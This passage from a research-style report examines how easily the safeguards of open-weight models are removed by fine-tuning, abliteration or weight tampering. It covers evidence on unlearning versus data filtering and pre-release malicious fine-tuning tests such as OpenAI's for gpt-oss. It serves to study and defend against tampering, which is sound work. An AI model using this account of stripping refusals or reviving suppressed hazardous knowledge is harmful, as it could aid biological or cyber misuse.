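To measure R, testers would have to define success beforehand, for example as a StrongREJECT score of 0.7 with at most a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro compared with the undefended model. They would then search over fine-tuning methods, data, settings and seeds, try attacks such as abliteration as well, and count the resources used in the search. Ideally, the testers wouldn't have designed the defence themselves.

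Current evidence suggests that R is often close to 1. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about as much training as in the undefended model. If abliteration works, resistance to fine-tuning hardly makes the attacker's job harder.

Even a high ratio may not be enough, because the starting cost is so low. Removing most of Kimi K2.5's refusals cost under $500 in computing. With R = 10, an attacker would need about $5,000, which might stop a curious amateur but not an organised group. A commenter in the forum discussion *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?* suggests planning for at least $1 million if the open-source community wants to unlock a model, which would require an R of about 2,000. For a state or a large terrorist group, the commenter suggests 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch.

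The case for making safeguards harder to remove is stronger when nobody is trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it only prevents accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, and CRL's result in *TamperBench* is modest evidence that this is possible. Such a defence would still have to leave the model useful enough for people to choose it over an undefended one.

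An attacker who deliberately removes a model's safeguards can post the result online for everyone else, whereas a burglar has to open each safe separately. A defence therefore has to make removal too expensive for even the best-funded person who is willing to share the model.

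## Testing whether dangerous knowledge is absent or only suppressed

If a model had no dangerous knowledge, making its safeguards difficult to remove would matter less, because an attacker who removed every refusal would still get useless answers. But it is hard to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or training has only suppressed it, because the model fails the same questions in both cases.

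### Refusing, suppressing and never learning

Suppose three models fail a test of hazardous biology. The first refuses to answer, the second has been through unlearning, and the third never learned the subject because its developer filtered it out of the training data.

A model that refuses to answer is easy to identify, because a refusal looks different from a wrong answer and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is usually enough to remove it. A model with suppressed knowledge and a model that lacks the knowledge may both answer at random, and telling them apart takes further training on the subject. If a little training brings back far more than the training text contains, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. If the score rises slowly during training, the model is more likely to be learning the material for the first time.

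Every model learns something from new text, though, so a tester needs a control to judge what counts as quick. The right control is a model of the same size and design that never had the knowledge and gets exactly the same fine-tuning. These invented scores are for a test with four options per question, on which guessing gives 25%:

| Fine-tuning examples | Model A | Model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
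| 0 | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 62% | 28% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 36% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 53% | 52% |

After 100 examples, Model A has gained 35 points and the control 2, so about 33 of Model A's points came from knowledge it already had. Model B's scores stay close to the control's throughout, as one would expect if it had never learned the subject. A tester without the control might see Model B rise from 26% to 53% and wrongly conclude that its knowledge had only been suppressed. Model B isn't necessarily safe, since an attacker with 10,000 examples can teach it much of the subject.

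Such controls are rare because they require pretraining a second model from scratch. A check that takes less compute is to fine-tune on text almost unrelated to the subject. If the score still rises a lot, the answers can't have come from the new text.

### Unlearning undone within 16 steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran 11 attacks on 65 models. All 65 were versions of one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, after unlearning of hazardous biology by one of eight methods. Five of the attacks were prompts and six tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP for the best version from some of these methods:

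| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompts alone are a poor test of whether knowledge is absent. The best prompt attack raised the score of the model with circuit breakers by two points, so a tester who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering restored 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed. TAR was far more robust, but Che and colleagues found that the TAR models often had trouble writing fluently, so little useful ability remained to protect.

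The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The study had no control model that had never learned the subject, but 64 excerpts from biology papers can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

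Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help testers of closed models, whose users can only send prompts. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. They then tried unpublished prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts could extract, though the estimate was too low for five models.

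Harmless fine-tuning and pruning (deleting some of the weights) tracked the success of prompt attacks better than harmful fine-tuning did. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. The 65 models share one ancestor, and most are successive snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

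### Models that never saw the documents

If unlearning leaves dangerous knowledge in place, an alternative is to keep it out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

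A model can do well on the standard WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side and has to give the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

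The main attack fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over about 10,000 steps. Two runs used LoRA and two trained all the weights. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with circuit breakers. The comparison is close to an ideal control because the models with circuit breakers had learned the subject before their developers suppressed it, the filtered models hadn't, and both got the same fine-tuning.

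Training on ordinary Wikipedia text separated the circuit breakers from the filtered models even more clearly. The circuit breakers soon stopped working, although the text taught the model almost no relevant biology. The filtered models' scores stayed the same. This is probably the study's best evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers on models of at least a billion parameters, and theirs used the most steps, the most distinct examples and the most examples in total. This scale matters because claims of long resistance for TAR and RepNoise had failed under better attacks. But a long attack isn't necessarily well chosen, and O'Brien and colleagues say that other kinds of tampering would probably extract more.

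Ten thousand steps also isn't many in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the same number as roughly enough to restore the lost performance, and estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more. They expect an attacker to have more trouble getting the data, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This seems right for a lone amateur, but it is less reassuring once somebody has collected such a dataset, because others can copy it for free.

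A filtered model can also use information it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breakers prevented this, so they complement filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning when the passages were also supplied. A person who can find the right passage could read a short answer there without the model's help, but a model that can search, read and combine hundreds of papers saves its user a great deal of work.

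Filtering training data seems to work much better for removing precise factual knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. Models trained on data without toxic text weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs little specific knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a request, so removing documents doesn't remove the ability.

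### When slow recovery has another cause

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the inference that knowledge is missing if a model recovers it slowly. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they point out that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers, but fine-tuning may be much faster from one set than from another. How fast a model learns a subject therefore depends partly on how its weights represent it, and an attacker can change that representation with little effort before training.

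Rosati and colleagues tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Under the same short attack, the unfiltered model reached 60% accuracy on questions held back from training, and the filtered model reached 45%. After a change to its weights that left its answers the same, the filtered model reached 54%. The unfiltered model, changed in the opposite direction, dropped to 43%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once the effect of such changes is taken into account.

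That conclusion goes further than the results. The attack had only 293 steps and three runs per setting, and the filtered model still finished six points behind the original unfiltered model. But more than half of the initial gap disappeared without any extra data, so a count of steps can't by itself prove that knowledge is missing.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, provide evidence from another direction. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models with up to about a billion parameters on filtered text. In some models, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to train the model to predict medical text *worse*. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

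| Largest model, about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The model that recovered most slowly had been trained to get worse at predicting medical documents. Suppression can evidently make a subject harder to learn than ignorance does, so a model that learns more slowly than the control doesn't necessarily know less. The filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, which also counts against the simple rule that quick recovery means knowledge was only suppressed. It may mostly have learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which would improve its predictions before it knew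 much medicine. The filter also can't have removed every trace of the subject.

The 20-fold increase is encouraging for defenders, especially because the increase was only threefold in the smallest model. O'Brien and colleagues had tried mixing false documents about biology into training and found no clear benefit, so the method of suppression matters. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and nobody has tried this on a model large enough to be dangerous.

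### Filtered models of genes and proteins

Developers also filter the training data of specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, was trained without data from a broad class of viruses, including those that infect people. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) reports the results of fine-tuning it on some of the missing data.

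The fine-tuned model predicted unseen sequences of this kind better than the original did. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on sequences from a different group of viruses, so the improvement didn't come just from extra training. Fine-tuning had restored some ability, but the model's AUROC on a separate task relevant to misuse was only 0.6.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so it's unclear from the study how much of the lost ability came back. The two comparison models show that the excluded data helps, but finding out whether filtering delayed an attacker would require an unfiltered Evo 2.

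Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and found that the effect of fine-tuning depended on how closely the test data were related to the fine-tuning data. After 50 steps, which took less than one GPU hour, the model predicted close relatives of the training examples as well as it predicted ordinary data. For more distant relatives, 1,000 to 2,000 steps brought little or no improvement. They also trained simple probes on the filtered model's activations before any fine-tuning, and the probes predicted some of the relevant properties about as well as a model trained without the filter. The filtered model had evidently learned something useful from related data that the filter had left in.

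Maiwald and colleagues added the missing control by pretraining protein models of five sizes, each with and without data from viruses. Filtering hurt the larger models more, because the unfiltered models improved more with size than the filtered ones. Fine-tuning on the excluded data recovered almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79 and took less than half a percent of the estimated computation for pretraining. The cost rose steeply with model size, but it started so low that it would deter hardly anyone who had the data.

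### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Few developers have an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to compare with the one they plan to release, but they may not need one to decide whether to release it. The attacker ends up with the same model whether fine-tuning revives old knowledge or teaches new knowledge. So a developer can test how dangerous the model becomes when a capable adversary does their best with it, without determining whether the knowledge was absent beforehand.

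Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter version in two ways, described by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. One used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting general ability. The other was meant to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the team trained the model on public and internal datasets and had it practice using a web browser. For hacking, the team gave the model access to a computer terminal and trained it on 264 security puzzles.

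The imagined attacker has technical experts, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It is far stronger than the attackers in most academic tests, and the simulated attack used OpenAI's own best training methods.

The team compared the results with other models for different reasons:

| Comparison | What it was for |
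|---|---|
| gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning | How much the attacker gains |
| o3, a closed OpenAI model | A model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | What an attacker could already download |

In biology, High means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Fine-tuning did not clearly improve the model's hacking, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing the frontier. They wrote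 that this finding contributed to the decision to release it.

OpenAI had also cut some biology-related pretraining datasets by about half. This had no visible effect on biology scores, judging by a comparison with o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same cut. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is perhaps unsurprising, since a model can learn a fact from the remaining documents.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR could only suggest changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR published the review under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text.

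METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published what score would count as High, so outsiders can't check where the threshold is. Being below o3 leaves little room for error because o3 was itself close to the threshold. When METR did its review, o3 was already above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the classification could depend heavily on the fourth, which asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 also fell short of experts on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI added.

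### Which later releases had the same test

The clearest later example is from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. These versions performed comparably to existing open models, and the company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

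Thinking Machines' test is less informative than OpenAI's because the company describes removing refusals but no further training to make the models better at dangerous tasks. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) likewise says the altered versions were meant to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed". Neither document gives the altered versions' scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to the best open alternatives.

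Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies this by assuming that a potential malicious user isn't an expert in developing language models, and says that Meta intends to try such tests in future. The assumption is hard to defend for open weights, since one expert can share the altered model with everyone. Meta also argued, more persuasively, that the model did no better than existing open models on dangerous tasks, but it compared them all without malicious fine-tuning.

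The UK AI Security Institute recommends these tests for open-weight systems, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls them a necessary step before release. But there is no agreed standard for how hard the adversary has to try, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously as an unsolved problem.

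### From a weak result to a safe release

If a fine-tuning attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Fine-tuning a closed model goes beyond what its users can do, so a model that resists it has some safety margin. Che and colleagues compare this to testing a building under several times its expected load. Testers of an open-weight model have no such margin in access, because attackers can change the weights too. Testers can only try to have more money, data or skill than the attackers.

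The attacker also has more time. Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60 on some test would be dangerous, and its adversary reaches 52. A year later, a specialist dataset adds four points, a better training method three, and a good search tool another three. No single improvement would reach 60, but together they raise the score to 62, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. Their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They used simple tools, although earlier research had found that systems that divide work among several agents do better. They also didn't continue pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. Doing so might help more than reinforcement learning, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

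The tools are probably the hardest part to predict. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model can use supplied information even when it lacks the underlying knowledge. Better search tools, larger collections of papers and other AI models that do part of the work can make an old model more useful to an attacker without changing its weights.

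Some checks make it less likely that OpenAI missed an easy improvement. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, which didn't help. In hacking, supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts added at most four points. These checks provide little evidence about methods that didn't exist in 2025.

OpenAI's claim about marginal risk is more robust than its claim about absolute risk. If attackers can already download a model that is about as capable, a new dataset or tool will probably improve that model too, so gpt-oss adds little risk even if the test underestimated its capabilities. The comparison was also biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous, because OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same malicious fine-tuning.

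Developers who rely only on marginal risk can raise total risk step by step. If ten releases each score two points higher than the best open model before them, none looks like a significant advance, yet the last is 20 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. To do so, a developer has to decide in advance what level is dangerous and stop far enough below it to allow for the data, methods and tools that attackers will have in the years when people can still download the model.
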